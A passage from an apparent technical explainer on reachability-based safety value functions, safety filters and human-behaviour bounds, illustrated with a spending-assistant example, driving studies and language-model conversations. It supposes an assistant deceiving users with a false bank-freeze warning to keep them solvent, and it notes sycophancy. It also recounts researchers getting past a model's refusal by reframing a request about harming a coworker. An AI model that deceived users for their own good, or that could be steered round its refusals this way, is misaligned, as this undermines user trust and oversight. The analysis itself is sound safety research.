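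With $c = 3$, a warning reduces the commitments to 2. The user still spends one unit more than they receive, so the funds drop to $m - 1$, and further warnings prevent another drop. A recommendation instead leaves $c$ at 3 and costs the user two units. The assistant can therefore achieve at most $V = m - 1$.

The Isaacs equation gives the same answer. At $c = 3$, warning leads to a state with funds of $m - 1$ and two commitments, whose value is $m - 1$. Recommending leads to a state with funds of $m - 2$ and three commitments, whose value is $m - 3$. The larger of these values, $m - 1$, is smaller than the present margin, so it is the value of the state at $c = 3$.

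The same calculation for every state and action gives this table, with $Q$ taken over the user's worst response:

| Commitments $c$ | $V$ | $Q$ of "warn" | $Q$ of "recommend" | Funds needed to recommend safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | 0 |
| 1 | $m$ | $m$ | $m-1$ | 1 |
| 2 | $m$ | $m$ | $m-3$ | 3 |
| 3 | $m-1$ | $m-1$ | $m-3$ | 3 |

The entry for recommending at $c = 2$ depends on the user's two possible responses. If the user keeps two commitments, the funds become $m - 1$ and the new state has value $m - 1$. If the user takes on a third, the funds become $m - 2$ and the new state, with $c = 3$, has value $m - 3$, one less than the funds. The adversary picks the second response because its value is lower.

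With funds of 2, $V$ is 2, but the recommendation therefore has a $Q$ of −1. In the worst case, it leaves the user with funds of 0 and three commitments. That is not yet a failure, but the assistant's best move from there is to warn, after which the user has two commitments and funds of −1. If the assistant had warned instead of making the recommendation, the funds would have stayed at 2 for a turn and then grown.

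In this example, the state with no funds and three commitments is the only one that is unsafe but not already a failure. To keep the user safe, the assistant only has to keep them out of that state and out of debt. This result assumes that users always obey a warning, and the numbers would change if they sometimes ignored one.

Pandya and colleagues define $Q$ slightly differently, starting from the next state's margin instead of the present one's. At $c = 0$ in the example, their $Q$ is $m + 1$ for warning and $m$ for recommending, whereas the two actions tie in the table above. The same actions are safe under both versions as long as the present state isn't a failure.

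### Sums of rewards

Most reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, also uses a value function, but that function gives the expected sum of future rewards, so high rewards at some moments can make up for low rewards at others. $V$ instead depends only on the worst moment, so better moments before or after it can't raise $V$.

Suppose the reward each turn is the user's balance, and we add up the rewards over the next five turns. If the assistant keeps warning, a user with funds of 1 and no commitments will have balances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. A user with funds of 3 and three commitments will have 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 16. The sum ranks the first user's state higher, but $V$ ranks the second user's state higher, because the second user's lowest balance is 2 and the first user's is 1, the current balance.

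Standard learning algorithms therefore need changes before they can compute $V$. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes a mismatch between additive rewards and reachability objectives that are not sums over time.

A sum of rewards can keep a system safe if the penalty for failure is large enough. In the earlier example, a penalty above 20,000 points per burn would have deterred the recipe chatbot. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for systems that involve no chance. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and discounted, meaning that later ones count for less, and that failure follows within a fixed time once it is unavoidable. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which the best-scoring policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns as much reward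 as any safe policy could.

But the penalty may have to be huge. If each turn's rewards count for 0.9 times as much as the previous turn's, a penalty 60 turns away counts for about 0.0018 of its size, so it has to be over 550 times larger to deter the system as much as an immediate one. Finding a large enough penalty also requires facts about the system that designers often lack.

Penalties work less well when the designer allows a small risk of failure. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a system can stay put or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the best policy within the permitted risk takes that action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the system always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, so the learning algorithm could settle on any of them.

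Even when a penalised sum leads to safe behaviour, its size depends on both the danger and the usefulness of the task. Massiani and colleagues show that a suitable cut-off can still recover the largest safe set from the sum, but the sum does not measure how close the user will come to running out of money.

### Probabilities of failure

Unlike $V$, a probability of failure weights each outcome by how likely it is. Suppose that users who can add a commitment do so after 10% of recommendations, and that the assistant will send one recommendation next and then warn on every later turn.

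A user with funds of 2 and three commitments can't add another, but the recommendation uses up a turn at full expense, after which the balance is certain to reach −1. A user with funds of 1 and two commitments runs short only by adding a third, which has a probability of 10% and would take the balance to −2. The first user is more likely to run short, but the second has the lower $Q$, at −2 against −1. For small overdrafts like these, the probability is surely the better guide to which user is worse off. The order makes no difference to a safety filter, which would reject both recommendations because each has a negative $Q$.

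Probabilities suit harms that either happen or don't. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) consider AI agents that might delete a database or send an irreversible payment. There is no obvious way to measure how close an agent is to such harm, so they bound the probability that it causes the harm before its task ends. They assign a value of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to safe stops. For every other state, they average the values of the possible next states under each permitted action and use the highest average.

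Baheri and Wei reverse the roles in Bajcsy and Fisac's game by assuming the worst about the AI and treating its surroundings as random, so their bound still holds when a developer swaps one language model for another. Computing a probability also requires data on how often each outcome occurs. They estimate these frequencies from logs of past tool calls and allow for error in the estimates, whereas computing $V$ requires only the set of possible human actions.

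Some methods combine the two kinds of information. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps one function for the size of a violation and another for its probability. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses a single measure, which averages the most serious violation over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the user with funds of 1 and two commitments, the lowest balance is 0 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. Its average is −0.2 over all outcomes, −1 over the worst fifth and −2 over the worst tenth. Shrinking the fraction therefore moves the measure from an ordinary average towards the worst case that $V$ uses.

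### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* also gives each state a number, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe set. In the version Wang and colleagues present for systems that move in steps, the function $h$ must be negative in every failure state. Wherever $h$ is at least zero, there must also be an action that keeps its next value at or above a limit that depends on the present one. For example, if the limit is half the present value and $h$ is 8 now, $h$ must be at least 4 after the next step and at least 2 after the second, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

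For the spending assistant, $h = m - c$ is a valid barrier function. Since $c$ is never negative, $h$ is negative whenever the funds $m$ are. A warning never lowers $h$. At $c = 3$, for instance, a warning reduces both the funds $m$ and the commitments $c$ by 1, so $h$ stays the same.

This function and $V$ can rank the safety of two states differently. A user with funds of 2 and two commitments has $h = 0$ and $V = 2$, while a user with funds of 1 and no commitments has $h = 1$ and $V = 1$. A user with funds of 2 and three commitments has $h = -1$, which is outside the barrier function's safe set, although warnings would keep that user's balance at 1 or more.

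This happens because many functions can meet the conditions for a barrier. $V$ has a single definition and always gives the largest safe set, but the safe set of a barrier function depends on who designed it and how. Wang and colleagues note that these sets are often smaller than they need to be. But a designer who finds a valid barrier function by hand doesn't have to solve the whole game, which can take far too much computation for a system with many dimensions.

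$V$ can serve as a barrier function in the step-by-step setting. By the Isaacs equation, the best action never lowers $V$ in the worst case, so that action satisfies any lower limit on the next value that is at or below the present one. In continuous time, barrier functions have to be smooth, but $V$ often has kinks. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) therefore defines a hybrid that keeps the largest safe set and limits how fast the value may fall. According to *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), the ordinary value function is the special case of this hybrid with a rate of zero. Such functions are useful in practice because they let a safety filter correct actions gradually.

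### What a number adds to a yes-or-no label

A classifier that labels each action "safe" or "unsafe" is simpler than any of these functions, but its usefulness depends on what the label refers to. If the label refers only to the next step, it misses the kind of danger that $V$ is meant to detect. For example, with funds of 2, recommending leaves the user solvent for the next turn whether there are one or two commitments now, so a one-step classifier labels it safe in both cases, even though the $Q$ values are 1 and −1 respectively.

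Pandya and colleagues ran into this problem in simulated driving. They trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure, and paired it with recovery policies. This did little to increase how often the car reached its goal safely, even with a recovery policy that did well when it drove the whole way. The monitor often detected the danger too late for the car to recover.

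A label can also refer to the whole future, in which case it is the sign of $Q$. That is enough to decide whether to allow an action. But two users with one commitment each get the same label even if one has no funds and a value of 0, while the other has funds of 5 and a value of 5.

The difference matters when the failure threshold is uncertain or changes. One calculation of $V$ covers every possible threshold, whereas labels have to be recalculated for each one. If the user decides to hold a reserve of 2 units, for example, the states with $V \geq 2$ are those from which the assistant can keep the balance at 2 or more forever. On a related point, Chapman and colleagues consider distances in general useful when nobody knows the exact boundary of failure.

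Using a number also lets us allow for errors in learning. If an estimate of $V$ is never wrong by more than 1, any state with an estimate of at least 1 is safe. We can't add a margin like this to a safe-or-unsafe label, because the label doesn't show how near the state is to the boundary.

When no safe action remains, a numerical safety value still helps the assistant limit the damage. With no funds and three commitments, warning and recommending are both unsafe, but their $Q$ values are −1 and −3 respectively, which gives the assistant a reason to prefer warning. A safe/unsafe label would not distinguish between them. Chapman and colleagues mention this situation, where some mild violation is inevitable and the aim is to avoid an extreme one.

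The size of $V$ is meaningful only if the size of the margin is. Replacing the margin with another function that has the same sign everywhere leaves the safe set unchanged, but can change any other comparison between values of $V$. If the margin is 1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it, $V$ takes only those two values and only labels states as safe or unsafe. Money and distance have natural units, but a designer would have to invent a scale for a harm such as humiliation, and then only the sign of $V$ may deserve much trust.

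$V$ also does not always show how few safe choices remain. With funds of 2, $V$ is 2 both for a user with no commitments and for a user with two commitments. The assistant can safely recommend something to the first user but has to warn the second, and only the action values show this difference.

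## Which human behaviour to guard against

The spending assistant could keep almost every solvent user out of debt because the example assumed that users would respond to a warning only by dropping a commitment. That restriction was part of the human action bound, the set of actions the analysis assumes the person might take. If the bound leaves out something people do, the computed safe set is too large and the guarantee is unreliable. Including too many actions shrinks the safe set and can leave it empty.

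### Operational design domains

Engineers write such assumptions into the operational design domain, the stated conditions that a guarantee depends on. Bajcsy and Fisac take the term from SAE International's standard on driving automation and also apply it to aircraft that must avoid each other. For these aircraft, the domain limits thrust and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). These limits come mostly from the aircraft's design, so they hold whatever the pilot intends.

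On a road, physical limits leave a much wider range. Suppose again that two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the one behind takes a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s². If the driver in front never brakes harder than 4 m/s², a gap of 4 metres is enough. If she may brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 30 metres. If her car may hit something and stop dead, the gap has to be about 86 metres. Only the assumption about the car in front differs between the three cases.

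Conversations have no physical limit like maximum thrust, so a bound can range from every possible action to the narrower version described earlier, which rules out knowingly reckless behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest first listing what the person might believe and intend, then listing the actions that fit each possibility. The narrower bound includes signing up for a subscription the user thinks is free, but excludes signing up for one the user has just said they can't afford. The assumptions also have to cover what people do between conversations, such as taking out a loan on another website.

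Assuming that people will not be knowingly reckless is risky where they often harm themselves knowingly, as with gambling. Bajcsy and Fisac's introduction mentions a language model whose dialogue fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. An analysis would miss that danger if its bound on human behaviour excluded knowing self-harm. Designers would do better to decide separately for each kind of harm whether to assume that people who understand it will avoid it.

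### The spending assistant under wider bounds

In the spending example, the user receives one unit of money each turn and pays one unit for each of up to three commitments. Suppose the user may now ignore a warning and keep the same commitments. With one commitment, the income still covers the payments. With two, the user loses one unit every turn they ignore the warnings, so a user who starts with 100 units and keeps ignoring them is in debt on the 101st turn. A user with two or more commitments can therefore end up in debt whatever the assistant does, however much money they start with. A user with one commitment might take on a second after a recommendation, so the assistant can safely recommend something only to users who have none.

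If the user may also take on a new commitment after a warning, the commitments can rise to three from any starting point, and the funds then fall by two units a turn. No state is safe, every action value is negative, and a filter that passes only safe actions blocks every action. The user's worst response is also the same after a warning as after a recommendation, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer the warning.

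A less drastic assumption is that users never ignore two warnings in a row. The table shows, for each assumption, the funds a user needs before the assistant can safely recommend something. The middle column is for a user who obeyed the last warning.

| Commitments | Obeys every warning | Never ignores two in a row | May ignore every warning | May add commitments after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
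| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never safe |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Never safe | Never safe |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Never safe | Never safe |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Never safe | Never safe |

For example, if the user has one commitment, a recommendation can lead to a second commitment, which costs them one unit that turn. The user can then ignore one warning, which costs another unit, but has to obey the next, so they need funds of 2. To use this bound, the assistant needs an extra entry in the state that records whether the user ignored the last warning.

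The verdicts also depend on requiring safety forever. If the assistant only had to keep the user solvent for the next 12 turns, a user who has two commitments and might ignore every warning would be safe with funds of 12, and a similar user with three commitments would need 24.

### Bounds from predictions of movement

Robotics researchers have used models that predict where people will walk to bound what a person might do. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), a robot has a probability for each place a person might be heading. It calculates how likely each walking direction is, drops those below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. For each remaining direction, it works out the person's next position and the probabilities it would then assign to their possible goals. Repeating this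 gives the set of places the person might be at each later moment, and the robot plans a path that avoids them.

In the running example, the person's walking direction varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the robot is sure of the goal and drops every direction less than 2% as likely as the direct one, it still allows for any direction within about 126 degrees of the goal. The robot therefore uses the model only to rule out the person more or less turning back. Errors in the probabilities don't matter as long as they leave the same directions above the threshold.

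Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared the threshold method with an ordinary probabilistic predictor and with one that allowed for every place the person could physically reach. Her simulated people walked to a goal in the robot's model, to a goal missing from it, or to a modelled goal by a detour around an unmodelled obstacle. When the model was wrong, the ordinary predictor led the robot to confidently plan unsafe movements. With the physical-reach predictor, the robot had to leave the area entirely to avoid everywhere the person might go. The threshold method gave safer plans than the ordinary predictor without the extreme caution of the physical-reach predictor.

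These bounds change as the robot observes the person, so it matters how quickly the robot can learn that its model is wrong. Bajcsy calculated that the minimum time for this in a simulated bookshop ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person was. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.3 to 3.8 metres in that time. In another of her examples, a robot collided with someone because its planner assumed that it would learn which way they were going sooner than it did.

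### Bounds that shrink and grow again

Hu and colleagues put the robot's learning inside the safety analysis. Their automated car stops allowing for a Segway rider's movements while it considers a rider unlikely, and allows for them again if the probability recovers. The value function already accounts for these changes. The guarantee depends on one assumption about the learning: nobody acts in a way that only one type would before the car has given that type at least the threshold probability. For example, the car must have seen signs that someone will cross a motorway before that person steps out. With a threshold of zero, the car always guards against every type.

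Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version of the crossing, small enough to solve almost exactly. In 1,000 simulated trials in which the person stayed within the bound, their policy never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A policy that guarded against every type also never failed, but took 6.27 seconds. A policy that relied on the most likely type was slightly faster, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of trials.

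They then used a more detailed version of the crossing, which needed approximate policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results against a person trained to cause failures within the bound, and against one walking imperfectly towards a goal. Unfinished trials include failures and trials that ran past 10 seconds.

| Car's policy | Trained adversary: failed | Trained adversary: unfinished | Ordinary walker: failed | Ordinary walker: unfinished |
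|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 40.7% | 40.7% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Ignores types that are unlikely now | 31.2% | 39.5% | 6% | 14.5% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Deception Game | 5.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The policy that guarded against every type also failed more often than the Deception Game policy, even though its bound was wider. Hu and colleagues describe it as safe but overly conservative, which doesn't fit a failure rate of 22.3%. The wider bound probably made the problem harder for the learning algorithm to solve, so it led to a worse policy despite being safer in theory. The Deception Game policy's failure rate rose to 36.4% when the adversary could act outside that policy's bound.

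In a third test, the bound came from a neural network that predicted 64 possible paths for an oncoming car at a real intersection. When that car suddenly turned left, the Deception Game policy avoided it, while a comparison planner, which only updated its plan with each new prediction, crashed. This evidence is limited because the main test covered a single intersection and the researchers chose the failure set by hand.

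### Language models as simulated users

For conversations, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model to play the user. The prompt would describe the operational design domain, and the model would generate many possible replies to a chatbot's message, including hostile and goal-directed ones. This could cover far more situations than handwritten rules, since language models have learned a lot about how people talk. They do not report testing the idea.

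A bound on human behaviour has to include rare actions, but sampling mostly produces common ones. If a simulated user makes a dangerous reply 1% of the time, 100 independent samples will miss it about 37% of the time, and even 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Asking specifically for dangerous replies should help, but the designer still can't tell whether the resulting list is complete. A language model may also leave out actions people take without typing, such as pressing start on the microwave.

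### Is worst-case analysis too cautious?

The strongest evidence that a policy can be too cautious comes from the crossing test, where the policy that guarded against every type of walker failed to finish more than half its trials with an ordinary one. Bajcsy found something similar with a simulated car joining traffic. When the car allowed for anything the other driver could do, it made an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre and gave up merging, although the other driver tended to cooperate.

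The usual remedy is to narrow the bound on human behaviour. Bajcsy's car used a smaller unsafe set when the other driver behaved cooperatively, and returned to the full set when the driver stopped fitting the model. A version of the car that didn't check for this mismatch, and so didn't return to the full set, crashed.

Christie and Losey tested their designer-set limits on human actions in a user study. People said they felt safer around a drone using this method than around the alternatives, and described it as more predictable and attentive. It also finished tasks faster than the approximate game-based methods the researchers compared it with. So guarding against a limited worst case doesn't have to make a machine slow or unpleasant to be around.

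Narrowing the bound hides the problem if some users really do take on commitments after a warning. In that case, it is better to give the assistant a stronger action, such as refusing to set up new commitments. If users had no other way to make them, those with zero or one commitment would be safe again, even if they ignored every warning. When a realistic bound leaves no safe state, the analysis has shown that advice alone can't keep these users safe.

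Bajcsy and Fisac describe finding "appropriate pessimism" as an open challenge. Designers do not yet have a general method for choosing how wide a bound on human behaviour should be, and they have little data on conversations to base one on.

### People who exploit a cautious machine

Cautious automated cars can also change how people behave. If drivers learn that these cars always give way, they may start cutting in front of them. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models this with large populations of human drivers and automated cars that meet repeatedly. In each encounter, each side is either cautious or aggressive, and over time humans move towards whichever choice brings them higher rewards. The rewards count distance travelled and fuel but leave out the risk of a crash, because the researchers assume that people give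 little weight to rare dangers.

Zhang and colleagues simulated two vehicles meeting on a narrow road with gravel beside it. If both slow down, they can pass on the paved part. If only the automated car is cautious, it keeps its safety distance by moving onto the gravel. In one version, a human driver scores 65.5 points by being cautious towards a cautious car and 96.8 by being aggressive. They prove that if the automated cars are always cautious and humans score higher by being aggressive towards them, all the humans eventually become aggressive.

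The effect on safety depends on the situation. The table gives the probability of a crash per encounter in four versions of the road, which differ in speeds, steering disturbances and fuel costs.

| Version | Both cautious | Only the automated car cautious | Both aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 |
| B | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 |
| C | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 |
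| D | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 |

Exploitation raises the risk by about 40% in version A and about 26% in version C. In B and D it lowers the risk, because one driver going first is safer than both slowing down. In all four versions, the crash risk is highest when both sides are aggressive, so the automated car is still safer being cautious once human drivers have become aggressive.

Zhang and colleagues propose making the cars less predictable so that human drivers gain nothing from aggression. Under their rewards in version A, this happens when the cars are cautious about 74% of the time. If all human drivers then stayed cautious, the crash risk would be about 0.00086, lower than the 0.00109 that results when the cars are always cautious. But the cars would have to ignore their safety distance in about a quarter of encounters, which a developer would find hard to defend after a crash,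 especially if the human driver had been cautious.

This study involved no human participants, and its payoffs are for an invented road. But the worry has some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which people exploited bots that always cooperated, and most of the people eventually stopped cooperating.

Exploitation doesn't by itself break a worst-case guarantee. If the bound already includes drivers who cut in, the guarantee holds however many of them do it, though the machine becomes less useful and faces risks outside the guarantee more often. Exploitation is a greater threat to bounds based on observed behaviour, because people may act differently a year after a system arrives than they did before.

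### Would probabilities be better?

A designer could instead predict how likely each human action is and keep the overall risk low. This avoids giving up on a user because of something that almost never happens. In the spending example, suppose a user with two commitments and funds of 5 receives a warning every turn. Each ignored warning costs one unit, and the first obeyed warning stops the loss, so the user runs short only by ignoring six warnings in a row. If everyone has an independent 10% chance of ignoring each warning, this happens to one user in a million, and calling the state unsafe seems excessive.

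Suppose instead that 10% of users ignore every warning and the rest obey every one. The first warning has the same success rate as before, but 10% of users now run short, which is 100,000 times as many. A designer with data only on first warnings couldn't tell the two populations apart. The worst-case analysis classifies the state as unsafe in both cases, which is too strict for the first population but right for the second.

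Predictive models have a similar problem in robotics. *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers generally design probabilistic models of human movement for accuracy and don't explicitly address safety. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the rare cases that cause accidents. In one of Bajcsy's demonstrations, a drone with fixed, high confidence in its model collided with a pedestrian. The drone avoided her, even though she turned unexpectedly, when it lowered its confidence each time her movements fit the model poorly.

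Probabilities work better when designers have plenty of data on repeated interactions and mistakes are easy to reverse. For serious harms and unfamiliar users, the threshold method is a sensible compromise because it uses the model only to exclude very unlikely behaviour, though someone must still choose the threshold.

### Manipulation

A system that plans several rounds ahead and accounts for people's reactions could use this ability against them. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that malicious or reckless developers could adapt their framework to manipulate users' decisions, perhaps for the benefit of a third party. They also note that simpler training methods have already produced sycophancy, where a system learns to tell people what they want to hear.

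They reply in part that the safety analysis does not require knowing which reaction is most likely. They also argue that a safety filter could help detect and limit manipulation if nobody could remove or alter it without authorisation, though they acknowledge that this would require standards and regulatory oversight as well as better mathematics.

Neither reply deals with an AI that manipulates users to keep them safe. Suppose the spending assistant's users often ignore honest warnings but always obey a false message that their bank is about to freeze their account. The safety value function counts only the user's lowest balance, so the lie scores better than the truth. The lie's advantage grows as the bound allows people to ignore honest advice more often. The equations don't rule out such lies by default, but designers can remove false messages from the AI's available actions or treat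 deception as a failure in its own right.

Influence can also be less obvious than a lie. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulated trials, a person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider to keep the car unsure. The car deliberately turned left, which led the person to move in a way that showed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely. Few people would object to this on a road, but a chatbot that provoked its users to find out what they were like would be much harder to accept. Hu and colleagues suggest that future work could apply their approach to detecting and preventing manipulation by language models.

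### Advice that anyone can use

So far the danger has been that people might harm themselves or have an accident. Some users want to harm somebody else, and a chatbot often can't identify them. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that a coworker might be planning to make them unhappy and asked what strategies to expect. It listed several, with examples of what the coworker might say. A user who wanted to make a coworker unhappy could get the same list by asking the second question.

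To find out whether better advice could avoid this problem, they model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The AI can find them, but both players see whatever advice it gives. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, for almost all such games, three conditions can't hold together:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
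- In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
- The AI gives the same advice to both, with no way to tell them apart.

The proof depends on how closely the attacker's and defender's strategies are related. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can identify which of his moves do best against it. He can then find how often to use each one by solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be easier than solving the game from scratch. The theorem assumes he can do this calculation and solve anything the defender can.

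A second model concerns missing information instead of computing power. Two players, a defender and an attacker, each search one of two places for treasure. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average. If it tells both players, she gets only half on average, so public advice gives her no advantage. In some other games, revealing only part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker.

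The result doesn't mean that every useful answer helps attackers equally. The researchers chose zero-sum games because help and harm are easy to define in them, and don't claim that most real interactions are zero-sum. When they asked the same chatbot for an answer that would help only a sincere user, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager. Such advice probably helps a target more than a bully, but it may leave out details the target could have used.

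A safety filter's human action bound determines which user behaviour it guards against. Suppose the failure set includes serious harm to a user's coworker. If the bound covers users who lie about their purpose, the filter has to withhold any advice that such a user could turn into that harm, even from sincere users. If the bound covers only honest users, the filter lets the advice through to everyone. The AI can treat the two groups differently only if it has evidence that separates them, such as a verified identity or earlier messages that a dishonest user couldn't easily fake.

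## Computing the value function

The value function of the spending assistant fits in a table with four rows, but most systems have far too many states to work out by hand. If a few numbers are enough to describe the state, a computer can solve the Isaacs equation almost exactly. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate the solution, but this loses some of the certainty that makes the method attractive.

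### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Cars and aircraft move continuously instead of in rounds, so for them the Isaacs equation becomes an equation about rates of change. Let $x$ be the physical state, $u$ the controller's action, $d$ the opponent's action and $f(x,u,d)$ the rate at which the state changes. If the analysis covers a period ending at time $T$, the value also depends on the present time $t$. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write the equation as

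$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ \ell(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*. The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how quickly the value changes with each component of the state. Multiplying it by $f$ gives the rate at which the value changes as the state moves, and the *Hamiltonian* is that rate when both sides choose their best actions. Under the equation, either the value stays constant while both sides play their best, or the present margin is the smallest there will be.

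The value function for the car approaching stopped traffic satisfies this equation. It equals the gap minus $v^2/16$, so an extra metre of gap raises $V$ by 1, and an extra metre per second of speed lowers it by about $v/8$. While the car brakes at $b$ m/s², $V$ changes at a rate of $-v + bv/8$. Under full braking, $b$ is 8 and the rate is zero, as the equation requires. If the car holds its speed at 30 m/s, $V$ falls by 30 metres per second, so one second at that speed took it from 13.75 to −16.25.

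Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that an equation of this kind identifies exactly the states from which the opponent can force a failure. If only the state at time $T$ counted, a controller could drive the system into the failure set and out again before then without it counting as a failure. Their proof prevents this by letting the opponent freeze the system at any moment. In the version above, the term $\ell(x) - V$ does so by keeping the value from exceeding the present margin.

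### Solving the equation on a grid

The standard computation starts at the end of the period and works backwards:

1. Lay a grid over the states of interest, such as 100 gaps by 100 speeds for the car.
2. At time $T$, set the value at each grid point to the safety margin there.
3. Estimate the slope of $V$ at each point from the values at neighbouring points.
4. Find the controller's best action and the opponent's best reply, which give the Hamiltonian.
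5. Step back by a short time $\Delta t$. The new value is the smaller of $\ell(x)$ and the old value plus $\Delta t$ times the Hamiltonian.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the start of the period, or until the values stop changing.

At the grid point with a gap of 40 metres and a speed of 30 m/s, the value starts at 40. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first step lowers it to 37, because the car covers 3 metres before braking has any real effect. The value keeps falling for about 38 steps, which cover the 3.75 seconds the car needs to stop, and settles near −16.25.

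Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a chase between two identical vehicles, one of the few games of this type with a known solution. The three-dimensional state consists of the vehicles' relative position and heading. They compared the computed boundary with about 240,000 points on the true one. The largest error was about the width of a grid cell, and the average error was less than 3% of that. They also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

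Their program is designed for accuracy rather than caution, so its errors can have either sign. A designer who needs a guarantee must therefore keep the system a small distance from the computed boundary.

### Why grids fail in high dimensions

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. At 100 points per dimension, the car needs $10^4$ points, the chase needs $10^6$, and a system with six dimensions needs $10^{12}$. Storing a four-byte value at each of those $10^{12}$ points would take 4 terabytes for a single moment in time.

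In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with up to three dimensions interactively. Four or five dimensions were feasible but slow. Bansal and Tomlin mention later attempts at seven dimensions, which used a grid so coarse that numerical errors quickly accumulated.

A good choice of coordinates sometimes reduces the number of dimensions. Mitchell and colleagues needed only three for the chase because they recorded one vehicle's position and heading relative to the other's, whereas recording each vehicle's separately would have taken six.

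No such trick makes a grid practical for a language model. Suppose a model represents a conversation as 370 tokens (words or parts of words), with 1,024 numbers for each. The state then has 378,880 dimensions. Even with only two points per dimension, the number of grid points would have over 114,000 digits. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) rule out grids for language-model embeddings and instead train networks to estimate the value.

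### Why reinforcement learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by learning from the states a system visits. The program keeps an estimate of $V$ and repeatedly moves it towards the right-hand side of the Isaacs equation, which it computes using the current estimate of $V$ at the next state. This works reliably when the update is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The equation then has only one solution, and repeated exact updates converge to it from any starting point.

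The Isaacs equation does not give a contraction. For the car parked 10 metres from a wall, an estimate of 3 stays at 3 and an estimate of 5 stays at 5, so the computation never reaches the true value of 10. The grid method avoids this problem because it starts from the margin, but a new neural network starts from arbitrary estimates.

Pandya and colleagues therefore use a remedy from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. It introduces a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

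$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z),\ V(z')\}$$

The AI and the virtual adversary choose their actions as before. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step.

To see why this update is a contraction, take two estimates of $V$ that differ by at most $D$ in any state:

- The term $(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)$ is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one result from the other.
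- Choosing the best or worst action cannot increase the difference. If the matching entries of two lists differ by at most $D$, so do their largest entries, and so do their smallest.
- Taking the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and the next value cannot increase the difference either, because $\ell(z)$ is the same in both cases.
- Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the difference to at most $\gamma D$.

For the parked car with $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimate of 3 becomes $1 + 2.7 = 3.7$, and an estimate of 5 becomes $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$. Their difference shrinks from 2 to 1.8, and both move towards 10.

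### The price of discounting

The discounted equation has a different solution from the original one. Suppose the margin will be +1 for $k$ more steps and then −1 for ever, whatever anyone does. The true value is −1, because failure is certain. Once the failure has happened, the discounted value is also −1. Each step further back gives

$$V_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}$$

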